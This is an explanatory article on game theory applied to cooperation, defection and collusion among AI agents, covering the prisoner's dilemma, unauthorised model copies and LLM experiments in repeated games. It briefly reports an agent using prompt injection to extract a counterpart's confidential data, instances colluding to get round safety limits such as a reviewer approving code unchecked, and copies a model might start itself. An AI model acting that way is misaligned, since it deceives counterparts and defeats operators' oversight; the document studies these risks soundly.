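# Cooperation and defection among competing AI agents, including unauthorised copies

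## What are cooperation, defection and unauthorised copies among AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, usually a language model with access to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment system. Agents increasingly deal with other agents, and the people they act for often want different things. Researchers study when agents help one another, when one agent gains by not cooperating, and who is worse off in either case. A newer part of the subject concerns copies of AI models that run without the permission of the people responsible for them. Much of the vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

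The clearest examples are in commerce. Companies already let agents negotiate terms with suppliers and close deals, according to PYMNTS's trade-press report *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is consulting law firms about how hard an agent should bargain for its user and how far it should trust other agents, according to a Financial Times story relayed in The Insider's *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями*. The Insider's article also describes how Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents. In one of them, an agent tried to extract confidential information from its counterpart with a prompt injection, which is text written to change how a model behaves.

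### Two purchasing agents

For example, two rival manufacturers, A and B, might each use an agent to buy the same electronic component. Each agent has gathered quotes and delivery records from different suppliers, and each firm would profit from seeing the other's information. The agents agree to exchange notes once. Each can send its real notes or doctored ones, and neither sees the other's notes before sending its own.

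If both agents send real notes, both firms buy well. An agent that sends doctored notes and gets real ones does better still, because it learns where the cheap stock is while its rival pursues a slow, expensive supplier. The rival does worst, because it has given away its own information and got nothing usable back. If both doctor their notes, each firm has only what it knew already. The table shows these results as payoffs, with A's first, in arbitrary units where more is better.

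| | B sends real notes | B sends doctored notes |
|---|---|---|
| A sends real notes | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A sends doctored notes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Sending real notes is cooperation, and sending doctored ones is defection, the choice that serves an agent's own payoff at the expense of the others. The standard letters for the payoffs are T (temptation) for the 5 from defecting on a cooperator, R (reward) for the 3 from mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for the 1 from mutual defection, and S (the sucker's payoff) for the 0 from cooperating with a defector. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains, any two-player game of this form has the same structure if T > R > P > S.

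If B sends real notes, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B sends doctored notes, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting in both cases, so it doesn't need to guess what B will do. The same reasoning applies to B, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have got 3 each by cooperating.

Mutual defection is also the only equilibrium of a single round, meaning the only outcome in which neither agent can do better by changing only its own choice. If both cooperate, either agent can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. If only one defects, the other can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting too. If both defect, an agent that switches to cooperating drops from 1 to 0. With these numbers, mutual cooperation gives the largest total payoff, 6, compared with 5 when one agent exploits the other and 2 when both defect. If the agents took turns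 exploiting each other, they would average only 2.5 each per round.

Promising honesty beforehand does not help by itself, because the agent still faces the same four payoffs. The option of walking away helps a little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an "optional" version of the game, in which either player may refuse to deal and both then get a payoff between P and R, say 2. Defection is then no longer always the best reply, because refusing to deal with a defector yields 2 and defecting on it yields 1. But defection is still the best reply to an honest agent, and the stable outcome is that both refuse. The firms each get 2 instead of 1, but they never exchange notes.

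Agents can face this trap even if they are unselfish, well built and faithful to their own firms. More generally, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that aligning each agent with its own user does not prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge. But the result depends on the game having only one round. When the same players are likely to meet again, reciprocity can sustain cooperation, as Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton argued in *The evolution of cooperation* (1981).

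### Free-riding in larger groups

A common model for more than two agents is the public goods game. Each player holds a resource and chooses whether to put it into a shared pot. The game multiplies the pot by a factor larger than 1 but smaller than the number of players, then divides the result equally among all players, whether or not they contributed.

Suppose the agents of four firms can each contribute up to 10 units of computing to a shared register of fraudulent suppliers, and the total contributed is doubled in value and split equally among the firms. If all four contribute 10, the total of 40 becomes 80 and each firm gets 20. If one agent keeps its 10 units while the others contribute, the total of 30 becomes 60 and each firm gets 15, so the firm that contributed nothing ends up with 25. If nobody contributes, each firm has 10. Each unit contributed produces two units for the group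 but returns only half a unit to the firm that gave it. Free-riding is taking a share of what a group produces without contributing to it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the temptation to defect grows with group size if the factor stays the same, because the return on each contribution is spread more thinly. For each unit given, a contributor gets back half a unit in a group of four agents but only a fiftieth in a group of a hundred. Large groups are normal for software that can run in thousands of sessions at once.

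Cheating means winning or scoring by means that the rules or the task forbid. An agent can free-ride or defect without breaking any rule, and it can cheat on a test that involves no other agent.

### Weights, instances and operators

An AI model is physically a file of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run it. Each running session, with its own task and context, is an instance. Many instances of a model can run at once, although people talk about the model as if it were one individual. Training a leading model is expensive and copying it is easy, so, as Hammond and colleagues observe, developers can spread the cost over millions of instances. The operator is the organisation or person that runs the system and has the right to direct and stop it.

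Two instances with the same weights can be on opposite sides. Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (2026) describes Project Deal, an experiment in which Anthropic gave 69 of its employees agents built on Claude. The agents advertised the employees' belongings, haggled and closed sales in Slack channels without human intervention. They made 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. In each deal, the buyer's agent sought a lower price and the seller's agent a higher one. Anthropic ran all the agents on behalf of individual employees, so an agent's operator and the person it serves can be different parties.

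### Rivals, unpermitted teamwork and unauthorised copies

These terms let us distinguish three situations that are easy to confuse. In the first, the purchasing agents belong to rival firms. Both agents have permission to run and bargain, and each firm can switch off its own agent but not the other's. If one agent deceives the other, the dispute is between the two firms, which can turn to contracts and courts.

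Even when a single operator has authorised every running instance of a model, the instances may cooperate in ways the operator never permitted. Suppose a company has one instance write code and another review it, and the reviewer starts approving whatever the writer produces. The company started both instances and knows that both are running, but it did not permit them to work together in this way. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes agent collusion as several agents coordinating to get round safety limits that apply to each of them individually. The operator can still stop every instance if it notices the collusion in time.

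An unauthorised copy is an instance of a model that runs without its operator's knowledge or permission. It might run from stolen weights on a stranger's hardware, or as an unapproved job on the operator's own servers, and either a human thief or the model itself might have started it. Whether an instance is authorised depends on permission, not on whether it does harm. The operator may have no way to reach or control an unauthorised copy, and an agent that deals with one may find that nobody is accountable for it.

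One of these situations can lead to another. For example, authorised instances that cooperate without permission could, in principle, start an unauthorised copy together. But evidence about one situation is weak evidence about the others. A test in which agents of rival firms lie to each other provides very little evidence about whether a model could keep itself running on someone else's server. Similarly, an unauthorised copy is not necessarily more inclined to help other instances of the same model than the authorised instances are.

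### With whom, and at whose expense

"Cooperation" is a neutral term here, because what benefits the players can harm others. In the story that gave the prisoner's dilemma its name, the two players have robbed a bank. They cooperate by keeping silent, so the prosecutor must settle for token sentences for firearms possession. This is the best joint outcome for the robbers but a bad one for the bank. Similarly, if purchasing agents A and B exchange real quotes, they pay less and their suppliers earn less, and a competition authority might well investigate rival buyers who pool their price information.

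Defection can also benefit people outside the game. Shops that undercut each other are defecting against each other, and their customers gain from the lower prices. Hammond and colleagues point out that many AI safety proposals also rely on models not cooperating, because they use one model to check or attack another. If an AI reviewer approves a colleague's code without properly checking it, game theorists would call that cooperation, but the review is of no use to the company.

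An agent can also cooperate at the expense of the person it serves. In a second Anthropic experiment, published in September 2026 and summarised by The Insider, employees had their agents trade books for them. Agents told to be as tough as possible got slightly better results. More cooperative agents sometimes knowingly accepted a worse swap for their own employee so that every participant would end up with a book.

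A report that agents "cooperated" is incomplete unless it identifies the partners and anyone harmed. There is no agreed test for when cooperation stops being acceptable. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion in simulated markets, follows a survey of anti-collusion measures by Idowu and colleagues in listing this "boundary problem" between harmful collusion and beneficial cooperation as an open challenge.

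### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The taxonomy by Hammond and colleagues sorts failures among AI agents by whether people want the agents to cooperate and by how far the agents' goals overlap.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite a shared goal. To demonstrate it, researchers trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on different rules for letting an emergency vehicle through. One copy learned American rules (pull over to the right) and the other learned Indian rules (pull over to the left). The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training. The researchers deliberately gave the models conflicting rules, so the percentage doesn't measure how often agents miscoordinate in practice. The test does show that two agents can block the road even when each follows a sound rule.

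In the taxonomy, conflict is any outcome between agents with partly different goals where another outcome would have left at least one agent better off and none worse off. One example is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. One such assistant is a nuisance, but if every diner had one, the restaurants would presumably be fully booked and half empty. Conflict overlaps with defection but is not the same thing. Mutual defection by the purchasing agents counts as conflict, because 3 each is better for both than 1 each. A successful deception does not, because no other outcome would help the victim without making the deceiver worse off.

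Collusion is cooperation that people did not want, typically in secret and at the expense of others. Many German petrol stations, for example, adopted adaptive pricing software from 2017. Adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 9% across all markets with some competition, and by 28% where two stations competed. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the programs had adapted their strategies to collude. The evidence is indirect, since it consists of margins rather than a recorded agreement. That is part of the difficulty with such cases, because it may be hard to say that the software intended to collude at all, and existing law may not cover the result.

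The Cooperative AI Foundation published the taxonomy in February 2025 and wrote in its announcement, *New Report*, that most of the dynamics it describes had not yet emerged. The taxonomy predicts that miscoordination will become rarer as models get better at communicating, but warns that conflict and collusion could get worse because they stem from agents' goals rather than a lack of skill. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing large groups of agents, goes further and claims that under certain conditions agents will "inevitably" drift into such behaviour, whatever their safety training. That would follow if agents maximised their payoffs as strictly as the players in the table above. A language model trained on human writing and then trained to be helpful may not, and experiments are needed to find out how closely its choices follow the payoffs.

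## When can self-interested agents keep cooperating, and what makes cooperation break down?

If the two purchasing agents exchange notes every week instead of once, what B sends next week can depend on what A sent this week, so a defection that benefits A now may hurt it later. Robert Axelrod's 1984 book *The evolution of cooperation*, which shares its title with his article with Hamilton, examines this repeated prisoner's dilemma. It assumes that the players can't make binding promises or walk away, and that they know nothing about each other except the moves each has made so far.

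### The threshold for cooperation

Later payoffs count for less than present ones because, according to Axelrod, players tend to prefer a payoff sooner and there is always some chance that they will not meet again. The discount factor δ combines both effects into the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. If an agent values next week's payoff at 95% of this week's, and the exchange has a 90% chance of continuing, δ is 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855. A payoff of 1 in every round is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 when δ = 0.9.

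Now assume that B uses permanent retaliation. It sends real notes until A sends doctored ones, and from then on it sends only doctored notes. If A always cooperates, it gets R in every round, worth R/(1 − δ). If A defects now, it gets T once. After that the best it can do is defect as well, for P in every later round. So A does at least as well by cooperating if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

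δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the standard payoffs, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 to A and defecting is worth 14. At δ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7. B faces the same calculation, so if both agents use permanent retaliation, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium (a cooperative equilibrium) when δ is at least 0.5. If the only reason to discount is that the exchange might end, this requirement is not demanding, because a δ of 0.5 means an average of just two rounds.

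When a player cooperates by giving up c so that the other player gains b, the threshold for δ simplifies to c/b. If a player gives up 1 so that the other gains 4, for example, cooperation can last if δ is at least a quarter.

Tit-for-tat is a milder strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, so a defector can end the punishment by cooperating again. Against it, A could defect every other week and collect 5 and 0 in turn. To make that unprofitable, δ must also be at least (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3 here. Tit-for-tat nevertheless won both of the computer tournaments in Axelrod's book, the first with 14 entries and the second with 62. The book proves that no strategy is best against every opponent once δ is high enough, because the best reply to a player that always defects is to defect, while the best reply to permanent retaliation is never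 to defect.

### Patience allows many outcomes

Patient players can support cooperation without permanent retaliation, and they can also support patterns other than full cooperation. The general result is the folk theorem. For two players, *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) shows that almost any division of the available payoffs can be an equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game if the players are patient enough and each gets more than the lowest payoff the other could hold it to. For the purchasing agents, that lowest payoff is 1, because an agent that always defects never gets less.

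Some of these equilibria are unfair. Suppose B sends doctored notes every third week and A puts up with it, because both know that any departure from this pattern will lead to permanent defection. A averages 2 per round and B about 3.7. With a discount factor of 0.75, neither agent can gain by breaking the pattern, even though A would much prefer an equal arrangement.

Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, however patient the agents are. If B is going to send doctored notes every week no matter what, A can only lose by sending real ones. So a high δ makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. The economist Eric Rasmusen (1992) summarises the theorem as the claim that an infinitely repeated game has many equilibrium outcomes. The theorem gives no way to predict which one a particular pair of agents will reach.

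A threat also has to be believable, and agents may not carry out a punishment that hurts them too. This is less of a problem in the prisoner's dilemma than in many other games, because mutual defection is already an equilibrium of the single round. The punishment also need not last forever. Fudenberg and Maskin use punishments that last for a fixed number of rounds, after which the players return to the original pattern. At δ = 0.9, two rounds of mutual defection are enough to deter the purchasing agents, because a defector loses 1.8 + 1.62 = 3.42 in present value and gains only 2.

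Patience supports collusion just as well. In an example from Axelrod's book, two companies charge high prices because each expects the other to do the same. A competition authority can therefore use the causes of breakdown below to break up collusion.

### A known last round

Suppose the two firms have agreed to exchange notes for exactly ten weeks. In week ten there are no later exchanges to protect, so both agents defect, as they would in a single round. In week nine, each agent knows that the other will defect in week ten whatever happens now, so neither has a reason to cooperate and both defect then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier week, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. When the number of rounds is fixed and known, the only equilibrium is for both agents to defect in every round.

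A random ending avoids the problem. If the exchange has a 90% chance of continuing after each week, it also lasts ten weeks on average, but the agents know of no last week from which the argument could start. They face the same situation every week, and if they are otherwise patient, δ is 0.9, well above the threshold. Games in Axelrod's first tournament lasted 200 moves, and for the second he drew the lengths at random.

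Backward induction, however, requires each player to be sure that the other will follow the argument to its end, and that the other is equally sure of it. Fudenberg and Maskin discuss work by David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson that relaxes this requirement. If A thinks there is even a small chance that B is the kind of player that really does reciprocate, A may gain by cooperating for most of a long but finite game, and B gains by keeping up that impression. But the result depends heavily on what kind of unusual behaviour A suspects. By varying that behaviour while keeping its probability tiny, Fudenberg and Maskin could recover every outcome that the folk theorem allows in the endless game. This brings back the problem of predicting which equilibrium the players will reach.

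### Defections that go unnoticed

So far, each agent has always known what the other did. In practice, B may be unable to tell a doctored delivery record from an honest record of a supplier that has since improved. Suppose B notices each defection with probability q, never raises a false alarm, and retaliates permanently once it notices. By defecting once, A gains T − R. With probability q it also loses R − P in every later round, which is worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) today. Cooperation therefore needs

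T − R ≤ qδ(R − P)/(1 − δ)

The same condition applies to an agent that plans to keep cheating until B notices. With the standard payoffs, it reduces to δ ≥ 1/(1 + q).

| Chance that B notices a defection | Lowest δ that supports cooperation | Average length of a relationship with that δ, in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 3 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 5 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 11 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 101 |

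The last column assumes that agents discount only because the relationship might end. With a detection rate of 25%, honesty is still in the interest of firms that expect to deal with each other for a year. At 1%, firms would need to expect about a hundred exchanges for honesty to be in their interest, and few commercial relationships are that secure.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

The opposite error is a defection that nobody intended. For example, a file transfer fails and half of A's notes go missing, which looks like sabotage to B. Under permanent retaliation, one such accident ends cooperation. If each agent accidentally defects in 1% of rounds, cooperation ends after about 50 rounds on average.

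Tit-for-tat seems safer because it punishes only once, but two tit-for-tat players can't easily stop. If A defects by accident, B copies the defection in the next round while A, copying B's earlier cooperation, cooperates. In the round after that they swap roles. They go on alternating, for an average of 2.5 each, until another accident happens. That accident is as likely to leave them both defecting as to restore cooperation. Over a long game the pair spends a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection. The average payoff is

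¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25

instead of 3. As *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* points out, two players who chose at random would do just as well. Making mistakes rarer does not change this long-run average as long as some still occur. It only means that the pair takes longer to sink to it.

This seems to conflict with one of Axelrod's own checks. When he reran his first tournament with a 1% chance that a player would misperceive the other's last move, tit-for-tat won again, and he concluded that it was relatively robust to moderate error. Both results can be true, because the tournament's games lasted 200 moves rather than forever, and a strategy can win by losing less than its rivals do. A firm that wants its agents to cooperate for years should probably give more weight to the long-run figure.

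The usual remedy is to forgive some defections. Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and sometimes cooperates after its partner defects. If both players forgive a third of defections, an accidental defection leads to only two retaliations on average before cooperation resumes. Forgiving more often would make defection profitable. A player that defects once against a generous partner gains 2. If it then goes back to cooperating, it risks a single retaliation, which would make it lose R − S, or 3. Even for a very patient player, the expected loss covers the gain only if the partner retaliates at least two-thirds of the time.

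A player using win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if the payoff was high (5 or 3) and changes it if the payoff was low (1 or 0). Suppose two players, A and B, both use this strategy and A defects by accident. A gets 5 and keeps defecting, while B gets 0 and switches to defecting. Both then get 1 and switch back, so cooperation resumes after two bad rounds. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak favour this strategy over tit-for-tat, partly because it can correct mistakes. But it is a poor defence against an agent that always defects, because it keeps switching back to cooperation. With the standard payoffs, the defector gets 5 and 1 in turn, an average of 3, which is the same as it would get from mutual cooperation. Since the 5 comes first, any discounting of later payoffs makes defection the better choice.

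Forgiveness also works badly when defections are hard to notice. If B notices only a quarter of A's defections and retaliates once for each one it notices, A expects to lose at most 0.75 for a gain of 2, so the punishment won't deter A however patient A is. Short punishments suit agents that sometimes defect by mistake but can see each other clearly, whereas longer ones are better for agents that rarely make mistakes but cheat in secret. If agents do both, the only obvious remedy is better monitoring.

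### Larger groups

It seems natural that cooperation should be harder in a large group, but patience is not the main reason. In the four firms' shared register, free-riding alone pays 25, full contribution 20 and no contributions 10. If the others respond to any free-riding by ending their contributions for good, the threshold is (25 − 20)/(25 − 10), or 0.33. For n players and a pot multiplied by r, the general formula is

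δ ≥ (n − r)/(r(n − 1))

For r = 2, the threshold rises to 0.44 with ten firms and 0.49 with a hundred, but never goes above 0.5. The temptation to hold back grows with the size of the group, but so does the loss if everyone else stops cooperating, and the two effects nearly cancel out.

The calculation assumes that everyone sees who held back and that the group shuts down the register in response. Both assumptions become less plausible as the group grows. Axelrod's book, drawing on work by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, lists what changes when more than two players interact: the harm from one defection is spread thinly over many victims, defectors may be anonymous, and no player has full control over what another receives. In a pair, B can retaliate against A directly, but a firm in the register can punish a free-rider only by withholding its own contribution, which hurts the honest firms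 just as much.

Accidents also become more frequent as the group grows. If each agent fails to contribute in 1% of rounds by mistake, a group of four has an accident in about 4% of rounds and a group of a hundred in about 63%. A rule that shuts the register down after any shortfall would end cooperation among a hundred agents within two rounds on average.

In theory, a group can still cooperate if it can work out who is responsible for a defection. Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, proved that very patient players can still reach the full range of outcomes when they see only noisy public results. Their central condition is, roughly, that a departure by one player must not produce the same pattern of results as a departure by another. A log of who contributed what would meet this condition, but a register of total contributions would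 not, because a shortfall of 10 units looks the same whichever firm caused it. The result shows only what is possible for very patient players, so a real group with a good log may still fail to cooperate.

### Changing partners

Retaliation works only if the victim meets the defector again. Suppose that after each round A keeps the same partner with probability s and otherwise gets a new one that knows nothing about A's past. A's punishment then lasts only as long as the partnership, so under permanent retaliation, cooperation requires δ × s to be at least 0.5. If A's δ is 0.9, A must have at least a 56% chance of meeting the same partner next time. If A can leave whenever it likes, it gains by cheating each partner once and moving on, however patient it is. Axelrod's rule that players cannot run away prevents this.

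Reputation can support cooperation between strangers. Under indirect reciprocity, agents treat a stranger according to how it has treated others. In a simple model, cooperation can survive if the probability of knowing a stranger's record is greater than c/b, the same ratio as before. Righi and Takács (2018), in *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, compared direct and indirect reciprocity in prisoner's dilemmas played on simple networks. Direct reciprocity outperformed indirect reciprocity as long as players' memories were sound. When memory was flawed, strategies based on reputation could take over and still support cooperation. Reports from within a closed circle of mutual acquaintances worked better than reports from anyone. However, reputation cannot support cooperation if agents can discard the names their records are attached to.

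Having many partners at once can also make cooperation harder, because an agent's interactions with one partner can affect how it treats another. For instance, it might retaliate against one partner for something another did. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018), in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, found that cooperation requires more forgiveness under these conditions.

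### How defectors invade

The calculations so far concern agents that respond to incentives. Evolutionary game theory instead studies which strategies become more common if successful ones spread. Strategies can spread without biological reproduction. Axelrod's version requires only that players keep using strategies that work and drop those that don't, as firms might with settings for their purchasing agents.

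When one defector enters a population of unconditional cooperators, it gets 5 per round while the cooperators get 3, so others copy it. If a share x of the population still cooperates, a cooperator meeting random partners averages 3x and a defector averages 1 + 4x. The defector's average is higher whatever x is, so cooperation keeps shrinking until it disappears. The population's average payoff drops from 3 to 1, which shows that selection can make every agent worse off.

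A population of tit-for-tat players is much harder to invade. With δ = 0.9, two of them earn 30 from each other, while a lone defector earns 14 from each tit-for-tat player it meets. A single tit-for-tat player does not spread among defectors, because it earns only 9 from each of them while they earn 10 from each other. But a small cluster can spread if its members have a large enough share p of their interactions with one another. They do better than the defectors around them when 30p + 9(1 − p) > 10, which requires p to be above 1/21, or roughly 5%. Axelrod took this as good news, because it means that reciprocity can get started in a hostile population and then resist invasion.

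Later work is less optimistic about the defence. Among tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators do exactly as well as everyone else because nobody defects. Their share can therefore grow by chance, leaving fewer players who would retaliate against a defector. Imhof and colleagues count this drift as tit-for-tat's second weakness, alongside its inability to correct mistakes. With δ = 0.9, a defector earns 50 from each unconditional cooperator it meets. Once unconditional cooperators make up more than about 44% of the population, a lone defector earns more than anyone else, and defection can spread.

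### Where AI agents may not fit the theory

Axelrod's book assumes that each player recognises the other and remembers their history. An instance of a language model may be able to do neither unless someone gives it the information. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026), the models knew what had happened in earlier rounds because the researchers included it in the prompt. If firm B starts a new instance for each weekly exchange and doesn't pass on the record, its agent cannot retaliate for earlier defections, and A has no reason to fear retaliation. B can fix this by keeping a good record and giving it to each new instance. The firm is then the lasting player, and the instances only act on its behalf.

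Payoffs and preferences are also assumed to stay fixed. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" to the prompt, all five models switched to defecting almost all the time. An operator can make such a change between rounds, or replace the model, and the other side might not find out. A long record of cooperation is therefore weaker evidence about an AI agent than about a person, because the agent that earned the record may no longer be the one playing.

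It's also unclear what discount factor an AI agent has, or whether it has one at all. Two of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3, played the same way whether the chance of the game ending after each round was 1% or 50%. When told there would be ten rounds, four of the five still cooperated in the last one, where defecting gives a better result whatever the other player does. These models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may calculate more carefully, but that wouldn't necessarily make them more cooperative.

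AI agents might also differ from Axelrod's players in ways that could help them cooperate. They might sign enforceable contracts, and instances with the same weights might be able to predict each other's choices.

The payoffs still matter. Axelrod stresses that his players need not be rational or even choose deliberately, because selection can favour successful strategies anyway. If operators compare results and keep the agents that earn more, defection can spread through a market even if no agent calculates that defecting is profitable. How quickly it spreads depends on how well operators can measure their agents' earnings and on whether they look beyond the next deal.

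## Do language-model agents cooperate or defect in controlled games?

Researchers test how a language model plays these games by describing the payoffs in a prompt, asking for its move, and telling it the result before asking again. In early experiments, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people typically do in a repeated prisoner's dilemma (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, *Nicer than humans*, 2025). GPT-4 was harsher, and kept defecting after the other player defected once (Akata and colleagues, *Playing repeated games with large language models*, 2025).

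Newer models vary widely in how often they cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers. They cooperated in between 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) and 71.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) of their prisoner's dilemma decisions. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-round versions of the game, according to meta-analyses that Affonso cites. The models probably do not differ because some misunderstand games, since all 25 played similarly when the task was to coordinate or compete.

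### Strategies of five models

A cooperation rate depends partly on the opponent, since even a tit-for-tat player ends up defecting against someone who always defects. Pal and colleagues therefore tried to find each model's strategy. They told five models that they were in an interaction "over several rounds", called the moves L and R, and used the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They asked each model what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible results of the previous round, repeating each question 50 times.

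All five models kept cooperating after mutual cooperation. Four always cooperated in the first round, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 41 of 50 trials. The models differed in how they played after a defection.

| Model | Cooperated after being exploited (of 50) | Cooperated after exploiting the other player (of 50) | Closest known strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | Win-stay, lose-shift |
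| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | Permanent retaliation |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 27 | Between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift |
| Llama 3.3 | 13 | 49 | Generous tit-for-tat |

A Forgiver player retaliates once after being exploited and then cooperates again, whatever the other player did in the meantime. When Pal and colleagues ran tournaments between the five models' strategies, Claude's strategy won 12 of 15 when strategies also played copies of themselves, and 11 of 15 when they didn't. But most other entrants were cooperative too. Forgiver has the same weakness as win-stay, lose-shift, because a player that always defects does at least as well against it as one that cooperates. When the game had a 1% chance of ending after each round, only the strategies of GPT-4o and Llama were still equilibria.

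The amount of history a model sees can also affect how forgiving it is. When Pal and colleagues showed the models the last two rounds instead of one, Claude defected if the other player had exploited it two rounds earlier, even if both had cooperated since.

The models responded better to changes in the cost of cooperation. Pal and colleagues fixed the benefit to the other player at 10 points and raised the cost to the cooperator from 0 to 10, so the discount factor needed for cooperation (c/b) rose from 0 to 1. As the cost grew, Gemini and GPT-4o switched from win-stay, lose-shift to permanent retaliation, and GPT-5 came close to always defecting at the highest costs. Claude kept the same strategy until the cost reached 10, where mutual cooperation is worth no more than mutual defection.

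### The last round and the next version

When Pal and colleagues announced that a game would last ten rounds, GPT-5 was the only model that defected in the last round, when defecting puts no future cooperation at risk. If both players are expected to defect in round ten, the same argument applies to round nine, but GPT-5 cooperated in all nine earlier rounds.

Affonso found the same pattern in newer Google models. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and in more than half of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth. It behaved like the reputation-building player described by Kreps and colleagues, who cooperates for as long as the reputation is useful. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in almost every first round and in 57% of last rounds, compared with 10–20% for people. Affonso suggests that Claude may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but acknowledges that it may instead not be applying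 backward induction. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round.

A partner of Gemini 3 Pro would learn little from the first nine exchanges about how the model will act in the last. A partner of any of these models also has to consider that an upgrade may change how often it cooperates. Cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 6% for GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. On these figures, a firm that moved its purchasing agent from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would nearly double the agent's defection rate, perhaps without noticing.

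According to Affonso, which company developed a model is a better predictor of cooperation than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability. It is still a rough guide, since cooperation rates among OpenAI's models alone ranged from 1.5% to 54%, most of the spread across all 25 models.

### Which strategies spread

A cooperative model could still disappear from a market if operators keep the agents that earn more. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, simulated this selection with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies and turned them into code. The strategies then played 1,000-round matches with the standard payoffs.

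Each simulated population had 12 agents. At each step, the simulation copied one agent, choosing higher earners more often, and replaced another agent with the copy. It stopped when all 12 had the same attitude. Zúñiga Bolívar ran the process 500 times in each condition, using three kinds of prompt for each of the four models.

When the population began with four agents of each attitude, cooperative agents took over most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutral agents in the other two. Aggressive agents took over in 2% to 27% of runs, compared with the third expected by chance. They did badly because cooperative strategies retaliated. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned 1.1 per round against its cooperative ones, which earned 3.0 against each other.

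Mistakes removed much of this protection. When each move had a 10% chance of flipping, aggressive agents won more often in all 12 combinations. When they also started with eight of the 12 places, they took over in 52% to 77% of runs. They would take over in 67% by chance alone, so cooperators no longer had much of an advantage.

Aggressive strategies also improved when the models criticised and rewrote their own work. Claude's rewritten aggressive strategies won 23% of the balanced runs, up from 2%, but they cooperated only 16 percentage points less often than its cooperative ones. They earned 2.4 per round from each other, so a population of them would do far better than one in mutual defection.

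The simulations show which strategies succeed, but not which ones the models would choose on their own, because Zúñiga Bolívar told them what attitude to adopt. Each model also coded its own strategies, so a strategy could have done badly because it was poorly coded. The result may not hold in larger groups. Zúñiga Bolívar cites work by Willis and colleagues in which newer models made outcomes worse in populations of hundreds of agents that learned from one another.

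### Familiar games and small changes in wording

The prisoner's dilemma is one of the most discussed games in the academic literature, so language models presumably learned much about it in training. A model that cooperates in an experiment may be repeating the standard advice about tit-for-tat, and might act differently in a situation it doesn't recognise. Labelling the moves neutrally, for example as L and R, only partly solves this problem, because the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 are also well known.

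Zúñiga Bolívar also used a prompt that hid the game in a story, such as a trade negotiation. With this prompt, aggressive agents won more of the balanced runs for all four models. The increase was small for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (from 2% to 5%) and large for Gemini 2.5 Flash (from 2% to 24%). This suggests that familiar wording makes some models look more cooperative than they otherwise would, although cooperative strategies still won most often.

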